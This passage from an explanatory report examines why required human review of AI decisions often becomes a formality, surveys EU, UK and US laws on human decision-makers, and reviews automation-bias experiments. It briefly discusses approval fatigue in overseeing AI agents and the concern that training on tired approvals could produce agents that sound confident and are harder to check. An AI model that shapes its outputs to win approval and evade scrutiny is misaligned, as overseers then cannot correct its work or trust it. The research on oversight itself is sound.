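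Professional custom could have the same effect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also describes the *Bolam* rule, under which a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper and that withstands logical scrutiny. If radiologists came to accept signing very accurate AI reports without reading them, a radiologist who did so would have a defence. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that whoever signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool drafted it, so lawyers currently have a strong reason to read what they sign. That reason would weaken if AI stopped inventing cases.

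Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that liability has a role because regulators can see that a firm has assigned and trained a human overseer, but not whether the overseer could rescue a case when the AI fails. A firm with capable people could show that they are capable by promising a large payment for every failure, since it would pay less often than a firm without them. If clients could prove only half of the failures, the promised payment would have to be at least twice the value of the job. Courts that award only the actual loss would not enforce such a promise, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving professional capability as a reason to award more.

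The argument depends on a model with calibrated rather than estimated values, and Bauer runs a compliance firm. The argument is also limited because the promise rewards whatever prevents failures, which better data would not change. If a second AI were a better fallback than a person, the promise would reward the firm that used the AI.

### Required forms and unchanged work

The audit calculation depends on somebody wanting to catch unread signatures, which Meyer and Rowan (1977) give reasons to doubt. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argue that organisations adopt the departments, professions and procedures expected by law and public opinion because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves the work. When these structures conflict with efficiency, organisations keep them and let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

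Decoupling is easiest where outsiders cannot judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they cannot as easily discredit a high-school graduate. Meyer and Rowan observe that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. They predict that such organisations will minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders, and add that outsiders often avoid inspecting.

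If they are right, an organisation required to keep a human reviewer will appoint one but collect little information about what the reviewer does. The audit rate will then be low because neither side wants to look, so the penalty needed to make reading worthwhile will be high. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls arrangements like this "fictional human oversight". According to the literature reviewed in *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, substantive review becomes ceremonial sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the AI's output is fluent enough.

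Meyer and Rowan do not regard all of this as fraud. Staff often act in good faith and make things work informally, so a hospital's official reviewer might sign everything while a nurse elsewhere catches the mistakes. The signature would then be a formality, but human judgment would still affect outcomes.

Vague laws make decoupling easier. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out what discrimination meant and how to measure compliance, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations in its summary of Edelman's 1992 article in *Organizations and Law*. Employers can comply symbolically by creating new offices and policies while changing little about how managers treat people. A duty to provide "human oversight" leaves similar room for symbolic compliance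 unless the law specifies what the person must be able to do.

### People who take the blame

Firms may also have reason to keep a person who does not really decide, because that person can absorb blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had limited control over it. The operator takes blame that might otherwise damage confidence in the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

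In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car's built-in safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were switched off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been partly at fault, since investigators raised concerns that they had been watching video. But Uber had asked the driver to stay alert while a machine did the driving, which people are known to do badly.

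Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. This suggests that people more readily blame someone who appears to have been able to intervene, as an official reviewer does. However, Elish studied public perceptions rather than legal liability.

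A signature can therefore be worth buying even if the signer has read nothing. Suppose it moves an expected $2 of blame or liability per case from the firm to the reviewer. The firm gains by paying $0.10 for the signature but would lose by paying $10 for the reading. If the firm allowed only eight seconds per file, the reviewer could not read the files however large the penalty for not reading them, so the penalty has to fall on whoever sets the workload.

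### Predictions

These models suggest that genuine participation should survive where others can observe the process, where audits make skipping it unprofitable, or where imitation costs nearly as much as the real thing. This leads to several predictions:

- People will keep using their own judgment where others can watch them do it, as in a supervised chess game, even if an AI would do better. They will defer more where others see only the finished work.
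- Where auditors check only for a signature, reviewers will spend less time on each case as the AI improves, while the number of signatures stays the same.
- Where auditors can detect unread files, reviewers will go on reading for as long as the expected penalty exceeds what they would save by skipping it, however accurate the AI becomes.
- Where people answer only for bad outcomes, they will review less as the AI's error rate falls.
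- Where sellers can imitate human work cheaply and buyers know it, buyers will pay little extra for a "human-made" label unless someone checks the claim.

These models leave out conscience and professional pride, so evidence that reviewers read carefully even when nobody could catch them skipping it would count against the models. So would evidence that buyers keep paying extra for labels they know are unreliable. This would suggest that buyers are paying for the idea of a human maker, which a seller can supply without employing one.

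## What laws requiring a human decision-maker demand

A firm that would rather automate will usually involve people only as much as the wording of a legal duty requires. Some duties require only a signature or a named person who is accountable for the decision. Others require human judgment that could have changed the result, and a few bar AI from the decision altogether. As written, few of the laws discussed here would accept a signature alone, but an inspector may not be able to tell whether the person who signed also exercised the required judgment.

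### Europe's rule against solely automated decisions

The best-known rule is in the EU's data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), usually called the GDPR. Its Article 22 covers decisions made by machines alone. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

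A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" is the weak point, because a firm whose employee clicks to confirm whatever the software recommends can say that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA disclosed the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added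 that its clients made the decisions. On that view, SCHUFA owed OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

The judges held that the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They reasoned that companies could get round Article 22 if the score were treated only as preparation. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

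So a bank employee's presence at the end of the process did not settle the matter, because the score had already played the "determining role". The court came close to asking whether the employee's judgment could have changed the result. But a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) described it as unclear whether a score is a decision, and noted that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling might not apply in the same way to a lender that behaves differently.

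The test also gets harder to apply as scores improve, because even careful loan officers would then follow them nearly every time. A bank worried about the ruling might encourage staff to override the score occasionally for appearances, which would add errors.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to let firms automate decisions needed for a contract even where a person could have made them. The proposal is part of a package on data and cybersecurity that is still in negotiation, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

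### Meaningful involvement in UK law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

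The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what it takes this to mean in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
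- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Meaningful human involvement has to happen in every case, before the firm applies the decision to anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement, and designing the system doesn't count either. The ICO also wants firms to keep a record of what the person did. In one of its examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

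This rule comes closest of those covered here to requiring genuine participation, but it is not yet settled. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as under consultation, with a statutory code to follow. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version of the guidance later in 2026. Article 22D also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, declare that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

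The same Act permits far more automation than the law it replaced. The old Article 22 banned solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions. The new articles generally allow these decisions and restrict them mainly when they involve sensitive data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. But Article 22C requires firms to tell people about these decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

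Those safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a firm that can show meaningful human involvement does not have to provide them, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *New ICO guidance on ADM*. This gives firms a reason to claim human involvement whether or not there was any. Suppose the safeguards cost a firm an average of $1 per decision and, as in the earlier example, reading a file costs $10 and signing it unread costs $0.10.

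| What the firm does | Cost per decision | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads each file and decides | $10 | Lawful, no Article 22C safeguards owed |
| The AI decides openly, with safeguards | $1 | Usually lawful |
| A person signs unread and the firm claims involvement | $0.10 | Unlawful, if anyone finds out |

Pretending that a human is involved is the cheapest option. If the ICO got good at catching this, the firm would automate openly for $1, since reading would still cost $10. Stricter enforcement would make firms more honest about their automation without making anyone think harder. It would push the firm towards reading only where the law still forbids solely automated decisions, as it does for many that use sensitive data.

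The ICO has found employers describing hiring tools as decision support when often nobody was meaningfully involved in the decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. *Humans in the lead*, a 2026 report on human review from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), warns that review must be more than a token gesture.

British intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would pass this test even if the officer given that opportunity never used it.

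### The EU AI Act and the ability to intervene

The main human oversight duty in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, concerns how systems are designed. Article 14 covers high-risk AI, which includes tools for screening job applicants and assessing borrowers. Developers must build these systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret, override or ignore its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no amendment.

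Article 14 lists what a person must be able to do, but it does not generally require anyone to examine a particular output before a firm acts on it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

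Article 26 separately requires firms that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as DLA Piper explains in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). A well-qualified reviewer who approved everything without reading it would defeat the purpose of both articles, but it is hard to identify the exact words the firm would have breached.

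A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that people trust accurate systems more and so notice fewer of their failures, which makes the most capable systems the hardest to supervise. The final text of Article 14 explicitly names over-reliance, so the post's complaint that the article does not acknowledge this problem is unfair. However, making people aware of a bias may do little to remove it.

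None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Lawmakers said that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. They also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker one to support their learning.

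The delay will still have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on using it unchanged without these oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

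### Reserving medical denials for clinicians

American states have written much more specific rules for health insurers, which often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Many of these rules are modeled on the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025. Under that law, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field may determine necessity, "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

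When an insurer refuses treatment, the law also requires its written notice to the patient's doctor to give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. State officials may inspect the AI tool and must check compliance in their periodic reviews of each health plan. A plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime.

California therefore requires both judgment and responsibility from the clinician, and specifies what the clinician must consider. But an insurer's AI may recommend a denial and summarise the patient's history for the clinician who has to confirm it. The law sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum time for making them. It makes denials more expensive, since software can't issue them alone. That could protect some patients even if the clinicians add no insight, because an insurer may not think denying a small claim is worth a clinician's time.

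Arizona's legislature removed a restriction on AI from its bill on insurance claim denials before enacting it. The version the state's House first passed provided that "artificial intelligence may not be used to deny a claim" in matters of medical judgment, and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a claim without individually reviewing it. The enacted *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, contains neither provision and does not mention AI. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, to exercise "independent medical judgment", and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

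The Arizona Medical Association, which proposed the bill, described it in *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair description of its effect, since an AI's recommendation counts as one from "any other source." But "solely" has the same weakness here as in the GDPR, because a director who also glanced at the file could claim not to have relied on the recommendation alone. The law also does not limit how many denials a director may review. At five minutes per denial, one director could review 96 in an eight-hour day.

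Seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) finds the same principle in all of them, that an algorithm must not have the final word on a denial. Three were in force by October, three more begin in January 2027, and Illinois's begins in 2028. They differ in what they ask of the human:

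- Washington lets only licensed clinicians deny a request as medically unnecessary, and the National Law Review reports that they must evaluate the specific clinical issues.
- Utah uses almost the same words as Arizona, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, and also makes insurers disclose their use of AI.
- Alabama forbids coverage decisions made by AI alone and expects them to reflect the patient's own circumstances, as Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) summarises it.

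The wording is starting to appear outside insurance. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes a bill, as amended in April, that would require clinicians in hospitals and doctors' offices to use "independent professional judgment" when they approve decisions based on software.

### Keeping AI out of the decision

Texas went further than its neighbours. According to the AMA, the main American doctors' association, its SB 815 bars the firms that review claims from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Adding a human signature could satisfy a law that bars only decisions made "solely" by AI, but the word "partly" makes the AI's part unlawful even with a signature. SB 815 still allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection, so an insurer could argue that a summary of the patient's records was administrative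 even if it led the reader towards a denial.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) bars AI from some parts of psychotherapy and requires a therapist's approval for others. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. But they may use treatment plans written by AI, subject to the therapist's "review and approval". The Act therefore restricts AI more tightly in conversation than in planning. A therapist who listened attentively but approved every AI-written plan unread would fail the duty to review, though the client probably wouldn't notice.

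American copyright law instead denies protection to work that no human authored. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler could not register an image with an AI system as its only author, because the law requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place.

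The ruling leaves people free to use AI as a tool, so the practical question is how much they must contribute. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control to be the author. Copyright still covers what a person writes or draws, and a creative arrangement or alteration of AI output. The Office had earlier refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen produced with at least 624 prompts, unless he gave up any claim to the parts that AI had generated. Allen had made hundreds of choices that could have changed the picture, but copyright requires human expression in the finished work, and human judgment about it is not enough.

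The Office also depends heavily on what applicants tell it. Thaler lost after naming a machine as the author. Someone who claimed to have painted the same image by hand would probably have received a registration, though they could have lost it if the lie came out.

The table sorts these rules by the least that would satisfy each of them.

| Rule | Least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| UK test for intelligence services | A person who has the chance to intervene |
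| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people are able to oversee and override |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human judgment that the AI's output does not determine, unless an exception applies |
| UK Articles 22A to 22C | Human judgment that could change the result, or open automation with safeguards |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Independent judgment on each denial |
| California SB 1120 | Judgment based on the patient's records, and a named clinician |
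| Texas SB 815 | No AI in any part of the denial |
| US copyright | Human expression in the work itself |

### The case for a human decision-maker

These duties exist partly so that people can contest decisions. An applicant whom a system has confused with somebody else needs to reach a person who can listen and change the result. The applicant also brings information that the AI may never have had, which is one case in which Lange would stop deferring to it.

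This makes review on request more promising than review of everything. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If every decision went to reviewers like the one who turned one error into four, there would be 40 errors. If instead only 20 people contest their decisions, 8 of them with good reason, and a reviewer corrects 6 errors and wrongly reverses 2 correct decisions, the number of errors falls from 10 to 6. The reviewer also studies 20 files instead of 1,000. But people who do not know they can object, or who lack the time or confidence to do it, get no benefit.

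Dignity is a separate reason to require a human decision-maker. Thomas Helbing's commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that the article protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". This argument does not depend on human accuracy, so it does not weaken as AI becomes more accurate. A signature alone does not protect dignity, because an applicant whose file nobody has read is still the object of a machine decision.

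The third reason, that someone should answer for the decision, requires less of the decision-maker. California's telephone number is useful to a doctor who wants to argue with the insurer, even if the clinician who answers barely looked at the case the first time. But a named person can also become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they could not control.

### Green's criticism and the replies to it

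In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that such duties can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that restricted solely automated decisions, insisted on human discretion or required meaningful human input. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as these policies expect, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, point to the official who has the final say, and hold that official responsible when it fails.

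Green would require an agency that wanted to use an algorithm to show first that the algorithm was suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight worked. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Schwemer and Koivisto (2025), in *A Warm Body in the Loop*, have similar doubts about EU law. They think the AI Act presumes that overseers have "almost superhuman capacities", and that lawmakers trust humans partly because human failings are familiar. That trust could protect bad practices merely because people carry them out. But Schwemer and Koivisto would define terms such as oversight, intervention and review clearly and consistently before deciding where humans should stay involved.

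One reply to Green is that regulators have become more exacting. DLA Piper describes a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The checklist covers decision logs, the rate at which reviewers detect errors, and reviewers' authority to suspend the system. Error-detection rates are the kind of evidence Green would require before a system is used, but the checklist helps an institution assess its oversight after it has decided to have a system. DLA Piper also warns that where reviewers lack time, information and authority, their review can become "an evidentiary label".

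Green's case is strongest against routine review meant to catch errors. It is weaker against review requested by someone with new information, and it does not address the argument from dignity. Repealing an imperfect duty also would not create Green's alternative. When the UK Parliament relaxed the ban on solely automated decisions, it put safeguards in place, but they do not require a firm to prove in advance that its system is suitable.

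The charge of legitimising bad systems fits one feature of the UK law very well. If a firm passes off an unread signature as meaningful involvement, the applicant loses both the human judgment and the Article 22C right to contest its absence. Parliament could remove this incentive to pretend by giving everyone who faces a significant decision the same Article 22C rights, whether or not a person took part in it.

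## Experiments on people asked to check an AI's decisions

Green's main objection to oversight laws was that people mostly cannot do what the laws require. Experimenters can test this directly by giving reviewers an AI's recommendations, making some of them wrong on purpose, and counting how many of the wrong ones the reviewers accept.

### How experimenters measure automation bias

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They watched gauges and a map while keeping a symbol on a moving target. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map could not.

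On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time. These are errors of commission. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

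Counting the errors that reviewers let through overstates automation bias, because people would have made some of the same mistakes on their own. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI in cases where the AI was wrong. With the AI, clinicians got 53% of these cases right, so they accepted 47% of its errors. Without it, they got 63% right and made the same wrong diagnosis in the other 37%. The AI's advice therefore explains about 10 of the 47 percentage points.

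Another method is to record a person's judgment, show them the AI's, and see whether they change their mind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. The AI generally improved diagnoses, but the paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that people dropped a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting loss of accuracy larger. People changed their minds more often in the ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* combines, switching to the AI's answer about 20% of the time when they disagreed with an AI that was wrong.

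### Professionals given wrong advice

Training people to use AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

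The experimenters planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The 73.3% average understates the effect of the errors because it includes the three cases without any. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the first group scored only about 62% on the three with errors.

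People miss some mistakes even when spotting them takes no expertise. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also got a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The experimenters told half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an AI had.

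When the proposed mark was too harsh, the marks teachers gave differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. The paper's regression estimates the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22%, which is larger than the raw difference. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. So teachers were less likely to fully correct an AI's mark when it was too harsh than when it was too generous.

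Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because teachers on average rated the AI well below the human colleague. Teachers in both groups also left about half of the three-point error uncorrected, so a large part of the problem was reluctance to change any mark someone else had proposed.

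Other studies have found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 0.6% of observations, including 0.2% in which they adopted its error. Both percentages are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 5% of observations, pathologists would have adopted 4% of its errors.

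The largest estimate comes from an older study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. But the experimenters first showed the radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row to make the system seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, an error rate that few hospitals would accept.

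### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias among students in a simulated cockpit. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That result came from an analysis done after the experiment, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, an employer would gain more by choosing conscientious reviewers than by imposing accountability.

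*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people lose control over the decision. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on how many actions an AI blocked as unsafe, each participant could choose from six, four, two or one. The last flight always ended in a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

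People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash. They also decided faster and more accurately, as expected when the only action left was the right one. They could reject that action, but doing so could not save the drone, so their participation was nominal. People with two, four or six actions felt about equally responsible, and having fewer options within that range did not significantly improve their accuracy.

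Faas and colleagues warn that designers might therefore offer pseudo-choices, options that cannot change the outcome, to get people to accept responsibility. They think offering pseudo-choices should not satisfy the AI Act. But they measured only how responsible people felt, and nobody in the study faced a penalty. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) does vary accountability for an AI's mistakes, but the experiment is due to run until December 2027.

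Accountability also needs someone who cares whether the reviewer did the work. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People usually consider machine rulings less fair than human ones. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed this difference, even when the review was minimal, though among some groups of participants it only narrowed it. So public demand for a human judge may do little to make the judge think.

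### Designs that might restore independent judgment

Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer may reduce how much they defer to it, but deferring less does not necessarily make them more accurate. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both laypeople and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 American doctors did better seeing an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and could then revise scored 82%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final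 diagnosis and next steps.

Deciding first also took longer, at an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the average for deciding first rose to 723 seconds, about 15% above the AI-first average.

The order affected the AI too. In a sample of cases where it had read the doctor's answer, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who asks the AI for a second opinion may therefore get back some of their own diagnoses. Designers could avoid this by having the AI answer without seeing the doctor's view and revealing its answer afterwards.

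Explanations can make people follow an AI's advice more often without helping them tell when they should. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students AI advice with or without explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 52% of the time, but they would be a poor tool for a regulator who wants reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes.

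*Selective Prediction* found that withholding the AI's least certain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but that clinicians then missed more of patients' conditions. Warnings look more promising. In three experiments with medical tasks, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions.

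Employers could also make disagreement easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. In many workplaces, staff can approve a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output, giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training, and asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds. These proposals have not been tested. If planted cases made up 2% of the workload, they would add about 2% to review time. Loss of trust may be a bigger problem than the added time, because managers could use the results to rate their staff.

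There is better evidence for the scheme of separate judgments in *Beyond AI advice*, which improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points compared with giving people the AI's advice. But a second person had to settle disagreements in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so the scheme could take up to 50% more of reviewers' time.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Most of these experiments gave reviewers one recommendation at a time. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, give reviewers much more to follow. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone overseeing an agent may have to track its plan, the tools it uses and the files it changes, while the agent works faster than they can read. The overseer usually also wants the job finished, which gives them a reason to approve.

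Agents often stop to ask for permission, and users who get many requests can develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. If checking each request properly took five minutes, 100 requests would take more than eight hours. Mitchell and colleagues propose letting agents take routine actions without asking and grouping related changes for review, so people can save their attention for decisions that need it.

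They also worry that developers might treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that sound more confident and are harder to check. They infer this possibility from related research and have not observed the full cycle.

A search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise its actions. Mitchell and colleagues make this distinction in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found some adaptation, both good and bad, in interviews with 17 experienced software developers. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some took passing automated tests as a guarantee that the agent's code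 was correct.

But the developers also set limits before the agent started and worked out plans with it. A developer who rejects a bad plan has used judgment to change the result, even if they later skim the code. Laws that test for human involvement only at the final approval could miss this earlier judgment. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company, so their habits may not be typical.

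### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

In the trial with American doctors, the AI working alone scored 87%, slightly higher than the doctors who used it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no evidence that the doctors' judgment improved the result. The gap was clearer in laboratory studies cited in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. People given an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people without them, but less accurately than the algorithm.

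If the aim is accuracy, reviewers may defer too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as unrelated to what they had already seen for themselves. The paper concludes that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to send each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not to a radiologist with AI help. Radiologists would still use their own judgment, though presumably on fewer cases as the AI improved.

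Even the scheme of separate judgments helps only up to a point. Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, there are two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if at least two of the three judgments are, which has the probability

*q*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is higher than *q*, the accuracy of the AI alone, only if

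(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))² > *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

| Accuracy of each person | AI accuracy above which the people lower the result |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

People and AIs often find the same cases difficult, so their errors are not independent and the exact limits will vary. But people who are right 75% of the time can improve the decisions of an AI that is right 85% of the time, and will generally worsen those of an AI that is right 95% of the time.

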